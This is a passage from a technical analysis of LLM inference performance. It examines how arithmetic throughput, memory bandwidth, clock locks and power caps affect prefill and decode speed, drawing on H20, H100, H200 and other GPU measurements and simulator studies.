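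Larger speedups are possible. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an average speedup of almost 5× for Llama-3.1-70B with a method that can use extra GPUs for drafting. Ha and Kim measured speedups of 2.42× and 3.54× on the looped models Ouro and Huginn, using predictions from the early loops as drafts.

An arithmetic limit would reduce or eliminate this gain. Wang, Miao and colleagues define the number of tokens a chip can check without slowing down as its ridge point minus the batch size. For an H100 and 64 sequences, that is 231 tokens. Halving the chip's FLOP/s leaves 83, and cutting FLOP/s to a fifth leaves none. A single user has much more room, since checking four tokens uses only about 4 of the 295 FLOP per byte. Padding also helps, because drafted tokens can replace rows of zeros that the tensor cores already process.

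*JS²* (2026) gives some indirect support for this reasoning. In its tests, speculation stopped helping at smaller batch sizes on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, than on an A100. The chips also differ in memory bandwidth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of arithmetic throughput. Even if a limit on arithmetic made speculation useless, an operator could switch it off and still generate tokens as fast as memory bandwidth allowed, provided the limit left enough arithmetic for ordinary decoding.

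### Multi-token prediction and text diffusion

In multi-token prediction, developers train extra output layers alongside the main model to draft tokens further ahead, and the main model checks these drafts as in other speculative decoding. For GLM-4.5-Air, Liu, Yu and colleagues measured speedups of 1.3–1.8× on difficult science questions. The main model accepted the first drafted token 92% of the time but the third only 38% of the time, probably because the public version includes only one extra layer, which makes all three predictions.

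Text diffusion models work on a whole stretch of text at once and revise all its positions in parallel over several steps (*Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, 2025), which takes much more arithmetic per byte of memory traffic than normal decoding. For a 512-token prompt and a 256-token answer, *CDLM* (2025) calculates an intensity of about 439 FLOP per byte with one sequence, compared with about 1 for an ordinary model. Standard text diffusion is therefore compute-bound even for a single user, and any cut in FLOP/s would slow it roughly in proportion.

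Some diffusion models generate the answer in blocks rather than one token at a time. For blocks of 32 tokens, *CDLM* puts the point at which inference becomes compute-bound at about eight sequences, so one sequence would have an arithmetic headroom of about 8. If such models replaced ordinary ones, arithmetic throughput would limit single-stream speed much sooner than it does today.

### Launch overhead

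Sometimes neither arithmetic nor memory bandwidth is the limit. Chen compared the speed of single-sequence decode with the memory bound for 44 combinations of model, GPU and context length. With 2,048 tokens of context, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 81% of the bound on an L4 but only 27% on an H100. Across all the combinations, the median was 69% for the L4 and 26% for the H100. The A100 and L40S fell between them, and the GPUs with more bandwidth used a smaller share of it.

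Chen attributes much of the H100's shortfall to idle time between kernels. Chen estimates that launching a kernel takes about 30 microseconds, while running a typical one takes about 200 microseconds on an L4 and only 10 on an H100.

Before the test with CUDA Graphs, Chen decided to reject this explanation if the speedup was below about 1.15 on the H100 or above about 1.15 on the L4. The H100 became 1.26 times as fast, averaged over ten sessions, and the L4 became 1.03 times as fast. Software can also waste bandwidth where launches take very little time. At 16,384 tokens of context, Mistral-7B reached only 35% of the bound on an L4.

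Better software can make inference much faster on the same hardware. When Chen stored Qwen-2.5-7B's weights in about four bits each on an L4, the step time fell only from 62 to 59 ms with one common program, but to 17 ms with ExLlamaV2, which has kernels tuned for that generation of GPU. A modest hardware limit might therefore not noticeably slow a badly tuned program, and an operator could offset part of a stricter limit by improving the software.

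### Network delays and memory capacity

Splitting a model across chips adds another delay, because the chips have to exchange partial results in every layer. For one user of Liu's DeepSeek-style model, split across 16 H20s, each chip can read its share of the weights in 0.6 ms. Each token also requires 122 exchanges of 33 microseconds each, which take 4.0 ms in total and limit the speed to about 205 tokens per second. Most of that delay is again launch overhead, and Liu reports that CUDA Graphs can cut each exchange to about 10 microseconds.

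Adding chips still helps, but with diminishing returns. Davies and colleagues calculate that going from 8 to 128 chips multiplies total bandwidth by 16 but raises the single-stream speed of Llama-3-405B only ninefold, from 86 to 776 tokens per second at a context of about 4,000 tokens.

Memory capacity limits how many sequences can run together. For Llama-3-405B, Davies and colleagues calculate 15.75 GB of cache for one user with a 64,000-token context and 504 GB for 32 users. Capacity can run out before arithmetic becomes the limit. If an operator splits the attention heads of Liu's model across the 16 chips, each chip must hold the entire compressed cache. Only about 70 sequences of 8,192 tokens then fit, but it would take a batch of about 225 sequences for the arithmetic to take as long as reading the weights.

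## What does Nvidia's H20 show?

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay under US export limits that applied to arithmetic throughput but not memory bandwidth. Like the H100, it is a Hopper chip, but it has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic throughput and slightly more memory and bandwidth. Comparing the two therefore helps test whether memory bandwidth sets the speed of decode. If it does, the H20 should generate tokens about as fast as the H100 but process prompts much more slowly.

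| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in FP8 | 296 trillion FLOP/s | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s |
| Arithmetic in BF16 | 148 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Ridge point in FP8 | 74 FLOP per byte | 590 FLOP per byte |
| Ridge point in BF16 | 37 FLOP per byte | 295 FLOP per byte |

Liu gives the FP8 figures, and *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the H20's BF16 rate. The H20 doesn't fully isolate the effect of arithmetic throughput, because Nvidia changed the memory as well.

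### Llama-3.1-8B on an H20

In the earlier example, an H100 needed at least 4.9 ms to produce one token for one user with 2,048 tokens of context. An H20 can read the same 16.33 GB in 4.1 ms. Its arithmetic takes 0.12 ms instead of 0.017 ms, but this doesn't affect the speed because reading the data still takes much longer. The ideal speed rises from 205 to 245 tokens per second, a 19% increase that matches the increase in bandwidth.

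| Batch size | H20 memory time | H20 arithmetic time | H20 step time | H100 step time | H20 speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 ms | 0.12 ms | 4.1 ms | 4.9 ms | 119% |
| 64 | 8.3 ms | 7.4 ms | 8.3 ms | 9.9 ms | 119% |
| 83 | 9.6 ms | 9.6 ms | 9.6 ms | 11.4 ms | 119% |
| 135 | 13.1 ms | 15.6 ms | 15.6 ms | 15.6 ms | 100% |
| 238 | 20.0 ms | 27.6 ms | 27.6 ms | 23.9 ms | 87% |

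The H20 becomes compute-bound at a batch size of about 83. Beyond that point, the time per step grows in proportion to the batch size, so total throughput stays at about 8,640 tokens per second, even though the H20's memory has room for about 297 sequences. The H100's throughput keeps rising with larger batches. It overtakes the H20's near a batch size of 135 and reaches 9,970 tokens per second at 238, where the H100's memory is full.

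At this context length, then, the H20 has 85% less arithmetic throughput than the H100 but at most 13% less decode throughput. The decode gap would be larger with short contexts, because the H100 would spend less time reading caches and could make more use of its arithmetic units. But the 20,000-token prompt that takes an H100 at least 0.43 seconds to process takes an H20 at least 2.9 seconds.

The H20 also has less room for wasted arithmetic. For a single user its headroom is 35, compared with 280 on the H100. If the software pads one sequence to 64 rows, as some H100 kernels do, the multiplications by weights take 6.9 ms on an H20. That is longer than the 4.0 ms it needs to read the weights, so the chip is compute-bound with only one user. On an H100 the multiplications take about 1 ms, which is too short to slow generation. Zhang and colleagues, who run H20s at the Chinese financial technology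 company Ant Group, dealt with this problem by swapping the roles of the two matrices so that the chip could process rows in groups of 32. Throughput rose by about 8% at batch sizes of 2 and 4, and by about 2% at larger ones.

The 19% in the example is close to a figure that often appears in policy debates. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference. Their figure was a projection. The research firm SemiAnalysis published it in November 2023, when Nvidia had samples of the H20 but hadn't begun mass production.

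Later writers repeated the figure as fact. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wrote that the H20 "is already 20% faster", citing the SemiAnalysis article in a footnote. Somala wrote in *Ban the H20*, a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second at peak and has 25% less delay between tokens at low batch sizes. The extra bandwidth alone would reduce the delay by only 16%.

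A real user might not see any gain. More bandwidth wouldn't shorten the pauses between kernels that slowed the H100 in Chen's tests.

### A large model on 16 H20s

Companies mostly buy such chips to run much bigger models. The DeepSeek-style model that Liu analyzed in July 2026 has 671 billion weights in FP8, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The figures below are for 16 H20s that split the attention heads, so each chip holds the whole compressed cache.

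With 64 sequences of 8,192 tokens, each chip reads 41.9 GB of weights and 36.8 GB of cache per decode step, which takes 19.7 ms. The arithmetic takes 3.0 ms, and exchanging results over the network takes 8.9 ms. The whole step therefore takes between 19.7 ms, if the three operations overlap perfectly, and 31.6 ms, if they don't overlap at all.

On 16 H100s with the same network, the arithmetic would take about 0.4 ms and the memory reads 23.5 ms. Even if the two did not overlap, the H100's faster arithmetic would save only about 2.5 ms compared with the H20, less than the 3.8 ms added by its slower memory. The data would also be hard to fit, since the weights and caches would fill almost 79 of each H100's 80 GB.

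The H20s run out of memory too, at about 70 sequences, before arithmetic limits their speed. Sparse attention reads only selected parts of the cache, which Liu calculates would cut the time for cache reads from 9.2 to 2.3 ms. But it doesn't let the chips hold more sequences, because they must still store the whole cache in case later tokens need any part of it.

Prefill, by contrast, is much slower on H20s than on H100s. For an 8,192-token prompt, multiplying by the weights alone takes about 606 trillion operations. If the chips run at half their peak rate, this takes 256 ms on 16 H20s and 38 ms on 16 H100s. Attention adds at most 25 ms on the H20s.

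These are calculated bounds. Liu measured parts of a real H20 cluster, which reached 81% of the rated memory bandwidth and 89% of the FP8 peak. Using the measured rates makes the bounds 15–24% longer but doesn't change which resource is the limit. Liu hadn't yet compared the predicted step times with those of the running model.

### Measured speed for one user

The newest measurements are from *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) by LMSYS, which publishes work on SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. The test ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an MoE model with 1.6 trillion weights, for one user on a server with eight H20s. These were a later version of the chip, each with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB per second of bandwidth.

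The fastest H20 run produced 271 tokens per second. The highest speed reported for Nvidia's much newer B300 was 383.7 tokens per second, or 1.42 times as fast. In the number formats used, the B300 has about 45.6 times the H20's peak arithmetic throughput and 1.67 times its bandwidth. The increase in speed is far smaller than the increase in arithmetic throughput, even though the comparison is loose because the B300 figure comes from a separate report and the H20's speed ranged from 183 to 271 tokens per second depending on the context length.

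The H20s reached this speed with speculative decoding, checking seven drafted tokens at a time. On a slower layout that split the model between two servers, LMSYS measured 38–39 tokens per second without drafting and 148–174 with it. Speculative decoding can evidently still speed up inference a lot on chips with weak arithmetic, at least when they serve only one user.

Reading long prompts took far more hardware. The same team needed four servers of 96 GB H20s to read a million-token prompt in 43.7 seconds. With two servers, it took 79.2 seconds.

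### Measured speed for many users

The H20 does worse when it serves DeepSeek-R1 in large batches. Zhang and colleagues ran the model on servers with eight H20s each, using separate servers for prefill and decode. With 4,096-token inputs, a prefill server processed 16,500 tokens per second and a decode server generated 5,700.

The most comparable H100 figures come from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025). Each of its servers, which also had eight chips, processed 50,300 input tokens per second and generated 17,400 at the same input length. The H100 servers were about three times as fast in both phases, which seems to contradict the idea that the H20 keeps up with the H100 in decode.

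The threefold difference in prefill speed is smaller than the specifications suggest, because the H20 server used about 52% of its peak arithmetic throughput and the H100 server used about 24%, assuming two operations per active weight. A chip with lower peak throughput is apparently easier to keep busy.

The decode comparison is less direct. The H100 team spread the model over 72 chips instead of 16, which left more memory for large batches. It also only simulated the effect of multi-token prediction. But the H20's low arithmetic throughput also limited the batch size. Ant Group offers three levels of service, each with a maximum time per output token. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

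| Maximum time per token | Sequences per chip | Tokens per second, each chip | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 12 | 423 | 35 |
| 50 ms | 32 | 675 | 21 |
| 70 ms | 48 | 714 | 15 |

Increasing the batch size from 32 to 48 sequences raised throughput by only 6%. According to Zhang and colleagues, both computation and communication were close to saturation at large batch sizes, and an H20 with 64 or 128 sequences couldn't meet the time limits.

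A test of speculative decoding suggests that arithmetic in particular limits the H20 when each chip handles many sequences. With one sequence per chip, checking four drafted tokens instead of two raised throughput from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 sequences per chip, the longer drafts lowered it from 675 to 554. Checking drafts adds arithmetic, which the chip had spare capacity for with one sequence but not with 32. Liu's ideal times are broadly consistent with this. When each chip handles attention for its own sequences, as in Ant Group's layout, arithmetic becomes the limit above about 24 sequences per chip.

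### Why the model's attention matters

DeepSeek's latent attention is a poor fit for the H20 because it reduces memory traffic by doing more arithmetic. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company StepFun, counts the bytes and operations for several models in FP8. At 8,000 tokens of context, its figures imply about 510 FLOP per byte of cache for DeepSeek-V3's attention and about 32 for Qwen3-235B's. The H20's ridge point, 74, is between the two. Both models' figures are below 590, the ridge point of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia used to sell in China. The paper accordingly calculates that decoding is cheapest on the H20 for Qwen3-235B and on the H800 for DeepSeek-V3.

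*GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) describes a form of latent attention that can adapt to the chip. The same model can store either a compressed cache, which takes 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, or an expanded one, which takes 5,120. Attention needs about 242 operations per byte with the compressed cache and only 16 with the expanded one. The table gives ideal times for attention over 8,192 tokens in one layer, in BF16 and without splitting the heads across chips. The H20-3e is the H20 version with 4.8 TB per second of memory bandwidth.

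| Chip | Compressed cache | Expanded cache |
|---|---|---|
| H20-3e | 15.4 microseconds | 8.7 microseconds |
| H800 | 2.8 microseconds | 12.5 microseconds |

On the H20-3e, the expanded cache is faster even though the chip reads more than four times as many bytes. Meng and Pan found the same pattern on each chip in kernel tests. The H20 therefore doesn't show that arithmetic is unimportant for decode in general. Its limited arithmetic throughput does little harm to models with ordinary attention and moderate batches, but an operator who uses latent attention can run into the arithmetic limit.

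### Comparisons at equal cost

Reinforcement learning offers another test, because a model in training must generate many answers before it can learn from them. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared six H20s with two H800s of about the same total cost. Both groups ran Qwen3-8B with prompt caching.

On math problems with long reasoning and few turns, the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s. On FrozenLake, a game that takes the model dozens of turns, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53% as long as the H20s. Caching didn't reduce prompt reading enough to make the H20 the better choice for this game.

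Much of the H20s' advantage on the math problems comes from their lower price. Six H20s have 3.6 times the total bandwidth of two H800s, but they were only 1.3 to 2 times as fast. The times also include other work, such as running the environment, and splitting a batch over more chips brings diminishing returns because each chip still has to read weights.

In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the cost per token on the H20 and H800 for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. Generation cost about 2.7 times as much on the H800, while training cost about 3.1 times as much on the H20. At the rental prices they used, $1.85 per hour for the H20 and $5.28 for the H800, these costs imply that an H20 generated tokens at about 95% of the H800's speed but trained at only about 11%. This is perhaps the clearest measured contrast between generation and training, although the H20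 was slightly slower at generation despite its greater bandwidth.

An agent's call involves both prefill and decode. The average coding-agent call in the earlier example took 5.9 seconds, mostly for decode. The specifications of the H20 and H100 suggest that prefill would be 6.7 times slower on the H20 and decode 19% faster. With those changes, the call would take about 8.7 seconds, or roughly 50% longer, although the H20 has 85% less arithmetic throughput than the H100.

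### What demand for the H20 can tell us

Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers. Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia produced over 1 million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China, and reports that orders jumped after DeepSeek released its models. IFP cites press reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth by April 2025. At an assumed price of $12,000 per chip, that is about 1.3 million more.

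Chinese orders for the H20 are only weak evidence that buyers wanted memory bandwidth and cared little about arithmetic. US rules barred both the H100 and the H800 from China, so even a company that badly wanted more arithmetic might have settled for H20s. The jump in orders after DeepSeek's releases does fit a preference for bandwidth, since companies wanted to serve the new models to users.

Buyers seem to have cared about arithmetic as well as memory. The H800 rented for almost three times as much as the H20, whereas buyers who cared only about memory would have paid more for the H20. Scarcity may explain part of the price difference, as Nvidia could no longer sell H800s in China.

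Huawei's Ascend 910C was the main Chinese alternative. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) compares it with Nvidia's H200, and its percentages imply that the 910C has about five times the H20's arithmetic throughput and four-fifths of its memory bandwidth. A company might therefore have chosen the H20 for its bandwidth, but it might also have been unable to get the 910C, because Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. In its April report, IFP estimated that Huawei had stockpiled parts for only about one million 910Cs.

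Software is another reason to prefer Nvidia. According to IFP, Huawei's software malfunctions often and is hard to fix, especially on large clusters. IFP advocates tighter export controls, so it has some interest in stressing the weakness of Chinese alternatives. Ant Group's deployment is independent evidence of Nvidia's software advantage, because it relied on programs written for Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as FlashMLA. Moving to Huawei would have meant replacing much of that code.

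Some buyers also used H20s for training. Tencent's public code for its model Hunyuan-Large mentions H20s, although its instructions cover only fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. IFP calculates that the full training run would have taken four to nine months on 2,700 H20s, and infers that Tencent probably had a larger cluster. Purchases for training are not evidence about decode, though reinforcement learning, which counts as training, uses the H20s mainly to generate text. Gao and colleagues describe clusters at Alibaba where H800s update the model and H20s do the decode-heavy generation.

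Ant Group used H20s for prefill as well as decode, even though the chip is least suited to prefill. Zhang and colleagues cite the chip's wide availability and lower cost, as well as its memory bandwidth, as reasons for using it. A later fall in orders would be just as hard to interpret, because Chinese regulators banned H20 imports in 2025, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

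## What happens when a real chip's clock or power is cut?

Slowing down the processor of a single chip is a cleaner test of arithmetic throughput than comparing the H20 with the H100. The cores of an Nvidia GPU, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), contain the tensor cores and share a clock. A tensor core does a fixed number of operations per clock cycle, so halving the SM clock halves the chip's peak FLOP/s. The main memory has a separate clock, so it keeps its full speed.

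There are two ways to slow the SMs. A clock lock holds them at a chosen frequency. A power cap sets a maximum power draw in watts (W), and the GPU lowers its clock whenever it would otherwise exceed that maximum. Most people who run these experiments want to save electricity, but their results are also the nearest thing to a real test of a limit on arithmetic.

### Early experiments

*From Words to Watts* (2023) ran Meta's early LLaMA 65B model on four A100s with a batch size of 64. Lowering the power cap on each GPU from 250 to 175 W made inference take 6.7% longer, and lowering it to 150 W made it 19.5% longer. These times cover prefill and decode together. *Splitwise* (2023) measured the two phases separately on H100s. Halving the cap from 700 to 350 W barely changed the time per output token but made prompts take much longer to process.

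Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024) explained the difference in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*. On A100s, power draw jumped to the chip's rated maximum or above it while the model processed a prompt, then settled at a lower, steady level while it generated tokens. A power cap therefore mostly affects prompt processing. The team preferred clock locks for POLCA, its system for fitting more servers into a data center's power budget, because a cap reacts only after the draw has risen too far. Locking the clock reduced peak power by up to 20% and performance by up to 7%. Larger models slowed down more. For the same 13% power saving, BLOOM-176B lost 5% of its speed and GPT-NeoX-20B lost none. But the lowest clock they tried, 1.1 GHz, was only about a fifth below the highest, so the experiment doesn't establish how far the clock can fall before decode slows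 down badly.

### Lower clocks on an H200

*The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, a May 2026 study by a team in Erlangen, Germany, tested much deeper cuts by locking the SM clock of an H200 at five settings from 390 to 1,980 MHz. The models had about 4 billion weights each and used four designs: ordinary attention with shared key-value heads, latent attention, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2. The last two replace most attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a growing cache. The team had converted the latent-attention model from an ordinary one, which it also tested as a control.

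Locking the chip's clock at 780 MHz, down from about 1,830 MHz without a lock, removed about 57% of its peak arithmetic throughput. With outputs of 1,000 tokens, this reduced inference throughput by about 1% or less at batch sizes from 1 to 32, except for the control model at batch size 32, which lost 4%.

The roofline model predicts this. The lower clock reduces the H200's ridge point from 206 to roughly 88 FLOP per byte, but multiplying the weights by a batch of 32 takes only about 32 FLOP per byte.

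Other results from the same study don't fit the roofline as well. At 390 MHz the ridge point would still be about 44, yet both models with ordinary attention lost some throughput even with a single sequence. With 16,000 output tokens and at least 16 sequences, they needed 1,590 MHz to stay within 5% of full speed. Longer texts lower the arithmetic intensity of ordinary attention models, so these runs should have had more spare FLOP/s than the short ones. A shortage of FLOP/s therefore probably didn't cause the slowdown.

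### Idle time that hid part of the slowdown

The short runs probably understate how much a lower clock slows generation, because the GPU was often idle. The Erlangen team used vLLM in eager mode, in which the CPU launches every kernel separately. At the default clock and 1,000 output tokens, the GPU was running a kernel less than half of the time. A lower clock made the kernels slower, but the extra time filled gaps when the GPU would have been idle, so each token still took about as long.

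The gaps could hide even a large slowdown in the kernels. Suppose the kernels' speed depended entirely on the clock, as in compute-bound work. Cutting the clock from 1,830 to 780 MHz would make them take 2.35 times as long. If they had filled 40% of each step at first, they would now fill 94% of it, and throughput wouldn't change. The flat throughput therefore doesn't prove that the kernels were memory-bound. The study's profile of individual kernels is better evidence, because it shows the tensor cores running at a small fraction of their peak throughout a decode step.

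A server that used CUDA Graphs, as in Chen's tests, would have less idle time to use up. The Erlangen team acknowledges that part of the slack it measured came from these idle gaps and that software like CUDA Graphs would change how decode responds to the clock.

Tests under realistic load do find less room to lower the clock without losing speed. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, served large MoE models on Nvidia's B200 GPUs, with separate GPUs for prefill and decode. A low clock lock on the decode GPUs reduced throughput by 31–33%, while the best lock they found for throughput reduced it by 3–9%. They don't give the frequencies, so readers can't tell what cut in FLOP/s these losses correspond to. *DualScale* (2026), which adjusts the clock as requests arrive, found only short and intermittent chances to run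 decode more slowly.

### Power caps

The Erlangen team also tried five power caps from 280 to 700 W. Throughput changed by less than 3% across that range, both in single-sequence runs of up to 32,000 tokens and in batches with about 1,000 output tokens.

The chip drew only 147 to 292 W in these runs, so even the lowest power cap barely restricted it. The results therefore don't show that decode tolerates a 60% cut in power. For one sequence and 1,000 tokens, the clock stayed at about 1,830 MHz in 13 of 15 combinations of model and cap. The other two readings were 1,590 MHz, which the team attributes to random variation in the firmware. Because the caps barely changed the chip's arithmetic throughput, these runs can't show how limiting that throughput would affect decode.

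With large batches and long outputs, the power caps did have an effect. When running the attention models, the GPU had to read a growing cache for every sequence, and its power draw approached 700 W. To stay under a 280 W cap, it had to lower its clock, which reduced throughput by up to 44%. The Gated DeltaNet model, which keeps very little cache, lost almost no throughput.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-weight model, on two RTX PRO 6000 cards. For a single request, the model generated about 48 tokens per second at power caps of 400, 500 and 600 W per card. At 300 W the speed fell by a factor of 3.1, to about 15 tokens per second.

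Each card drew about 420 W when no cap limited it, so the 500 and 600 W settings had no effect and the 400 W setting cut power by only about 5%. The long flat stretch therefore includes only one setting that limited power, and only slightly.

The steep fall at 300 W is harder to explain. Much of a GPU's power doesn't depend on the SM clock, so a modest cut in total power can require a very large cut in the clock. On the H200, for example, cutting the clock to a fifth reduced power by a factor of only about 1.5. Going from 420 to 300 W cuts power by a similar factor, 1.4, so the RTX cards might have had to slow their cores several-fold.

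But a simple shortage of arithmetic throughput doesn't explain the results of a test with batched requests. With four new requests arriving per second, the server used slightly less energy per token at 300 W than at 400 W. If the rest of the server drew about the same power at both limits, throughput fell by only about a tenth. Batching adds arithmetic, so a lack of FLOP/s should have slowed the batched requests more than the single one. The 3.1-fold fall is evidence that a power limit can slow decode, but we can infer little from it about how much arithmetic decode needs.

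Kim and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. Their decode GPU drew about 575 W without a cap when serving the MoE model Qwen3-235B. Throughput stayed flat down to a cap of about 430 W, then dropped, and at 350 W it was 36% lower. They argue that their results are compatible with the Erlangen study, because a cap has an effect only if it is below what the GPU would otherwise draw. The same cap limited the decode GPU 94–99% of the time with chat requests, but only 13–24% of the time with more than 32 simultaneous agents. Kim and colleagues work for a company that has a commercial version of the power controller they describe, and they chose the cap to benefit the controller, but the position of the drop doesn't depend on how good the controller is.

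| Source | GPU and work | Lowest cap with little loss | Loss of speed at a lower cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Words to Watts* | A100, batch size 64 | 175 W | 16% at 150 W |
| *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* | H200, short outputs | 280 W | No lower cap tested |
| Kim and colleagues | B200, MoE model | 430 W | 36% at 350 W |
| Luo and colleagues | RTX PRO 6000, single request | 400 W | 68% at 300 W |

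The first row includes prefill and measures the loss relative to a 250 W cap. The wattages aren't comparable between chips, because the loss depends on how far the cap is below the power the chip would draw for the same work.

### A 16-fold clock cut with almost no effect

In *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling*, Maliakel, Ilager and Brandic (2025) tested five models with 1 to 32 billion weights on one RTX PRO 6000, at batch sizes of 1, 4 and 8. They report that lowering the clock setting from 2,842 to 180 MHz changed decode time by about 1% or less, while prefill took an average of 26% longer at batch size 1 and 7% longer at batch size 8.

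The prefill figures are a reason to doubt the whole experiment. At 180 MHz, the card has about 6% of its original arithmetic throughput, so compute-bound work should take almost 16 times as long. Even if the card's ridge point were as high as the H100's 295 FLOP per byte, it would fall to about 19 at this clock, and any prompt longer than about 19 tokens would be compute-bound. Three of the four datasets had average prompts of 100 tokens or more, yet prefill for the 32-billion-weight model at batch size 8 took only 0.5% longer.

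Slow kernel launches by the host computer could explain the flat decode times, but not the prefill results. If the main processor launched kernels so slowly that the GPU was nearly always waiting, a slower GPU would make little difference. A small model gives the GPU little work per kernel, so under this explanation it should be the least affected by a lower clock. In prefill, however, the smallest model slowed down most, by 52% at batch size 1, and the largest model slowed down least.

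It seems more likely that the clock setting didn't hold, at least under heavy work. A GPU doesn't always run at the clock an operator requests. On the H200, the lock worked only up to 1,590 MHz. *XWind* (2026) found that on the H100, the B200 and the 80 GB A100, delays stopped improving above a certain clock setting because the hardware was already throttling itself to limit power. Maliakel and colleagues list the clocks they set but don't report the actual clocks during the runs. The setting must have had some effect, though, because measured energy fell by about 42% while the run time hardly changed.

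Two more results look wrong. With one sequence, the largest model finished 36.5% sooner at 960 MHz than at 2,842 MHz, although a lower clock can't by itself speed up the same work. Throttling at the top setting might explain that, but then the 180 MHz runs, which took about as long as those at 2,842 MHz, would also need an explanation. The paper also reports 21 joules per query for this model, while Luo and colleagues measured about 17.5 joules of GPU energy per token with a somewhat smaller model on two cards of the same kind. Half of the datasets had answers averaging 100 tokens, so the average query should have used far more than 21 joules.

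The two studies' speed results also conflict. Luo and colleagues attribute the 3.1-fold fall at 300 W to clock throttling. If they are right, a card that really stayed at 180 MHz, the lowest setting it supports, should have slowed down at least as much. Maliakel and colleagues found, as the other studies did, that decode is less sensitive to the clock than prefill, but their study is poor evidence that decode can tolerate a 16-fold cut.

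### What else a lower clock slows down

Even when the clock lock works, it doesn't change FLOP/s alone, because the SMs also send the requests that fetch data from memory, and they send fewer per second at a lower clock.

In *PowerSlider*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran CodeLlama-34B on an A100 at clocks from 210 to 1,410 MHz. At batch sizes of 256 or more, throughput rose almost in proportion to the clock throughout the upper range, as the roofline model predicts for a chip with a ridge point of about 156. At batch sizes up to 128, throughput stopped rising above about 810 MHz, and the smallest batches levelled off at somewhat lower clocks.

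A shortage of FLOP/s can't explain any of the drop in throughput for the smallest batches. With 16 sequences, the A100 wouldn't run short of FLOP/s until the clock was down to about 145 MHz, which is below the lowest setting. Li and colleagues explain that the chip can't use its full bandwidth when its cores run too slowly to keep the memory busy. The same effect could also explain the H200's slowdown with large batches and long outputs, when it had plenty of bytes to fetch and few idle gaps.

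The on-chip caches slow down as well. *GPGPU Performance Estimation with Core and Memory Frequency Scaling* (2017) found that the L2 cache on older Nvidia GPUs took about 222 core cycles to respond and could return one request per cycle, so its speed followed the core clock. In a benchmark from *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale* (2024), a lower clock reduced bandwidth when the data fit into the GPU's 16 MB L2 cache, but made almost no difference when the data were larger and had to come from HBM. Decode reads its weights from HBM, but those bytes still pass through the L2 cache and the links between it and the SMs. A moderate clock cut leaves these links fast enough to keep up with HBM, but a deep one may not.

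Researchers can also switch off some of the SMs. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) used this method on physics calculations rather than language models. If a fraction *x* of the SMs is active, work limited by the SMs takes 1/*x* times as long, while work limited by main memory takes as long as before. The gap between the measured slowdown and 1/*x* shows how much of the work is memory-bound. The clock can stay high, so the caches keep their speed, but fewer SMs can request data. Researchers have to use a simulator to slow one component without affecting the others.

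Idle gaps in these experiments make decode look less sensitive to arithmetic throughput than it would be on a well-tuned server, while slower caches and memory requests make it look more sensitive. Slowing only the tensor cores would avoid the second problem, so decode might tolerate a deeper cut in FLOP/s than in clock speed. The H20 results also suggest this. The H20 generated tokens almost as fast as the H800 with a small fraction of the arithmetic throughput, whereas the A100 began to lose decode speed once its clock fell below roughly 57% of the maximum.

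## Which parts of a chip slow prompt reading, and which slow token generation?

In a simulator, a program that imitates a chip, researchers can add delay to the L2 cache or narrow the memory bus, keep everything else the same, and run the same work again. No current chip lets an operator make either change in isolation.

### The path from memory to the tensor cores

A weight moves from main memory to the L2 cache. All the chip's cores share this cache, and each core also has its own small, fast memory (*KernelSight-LM*, 2026). An on-chip network called the interconnect carries the weight to the core that requested it. The core keeps the weight in its own memory until the tensor cores need it. Nvidia calls part of this memory "shared memory" because the threads running on one core share it.

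Each stage has a bandwidth and a latency, which is the delay between a request and the answer. The two are related:

bytes per second = bytes in flight ÷ latency

Bytes are "in flight" when a core has requested them but hasn't received them yet. If a memory can deliver 2 TB per second and takes 500 nanoseconds to return requested data, the cores need 1 MB in flight to use all the bandwidth. If the delay grows to 2,500 nanoseconds and the cores can't have more than 1 MB in flight, they receive only 0.4 TB per second, even though the memory's bandwidth hasn't changed.

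### Cutting one resource at a time

Ma and Forzani used Accel-Sim, which models a GPU cycle by cycle, to simulate an A100 running two matrix multiplications typical of language models. The prefill multiplication had 4,096 rows, one for each token of a prompt, and the decode multiplication had 128, one for each sequence in a batch. They then cut each resource to an eighth or made a delay eight times as long. If speed fell in proportion to the resource, it would drop by 87.5%. An 80% drop in speed means the work took five times as long.

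| Change | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|
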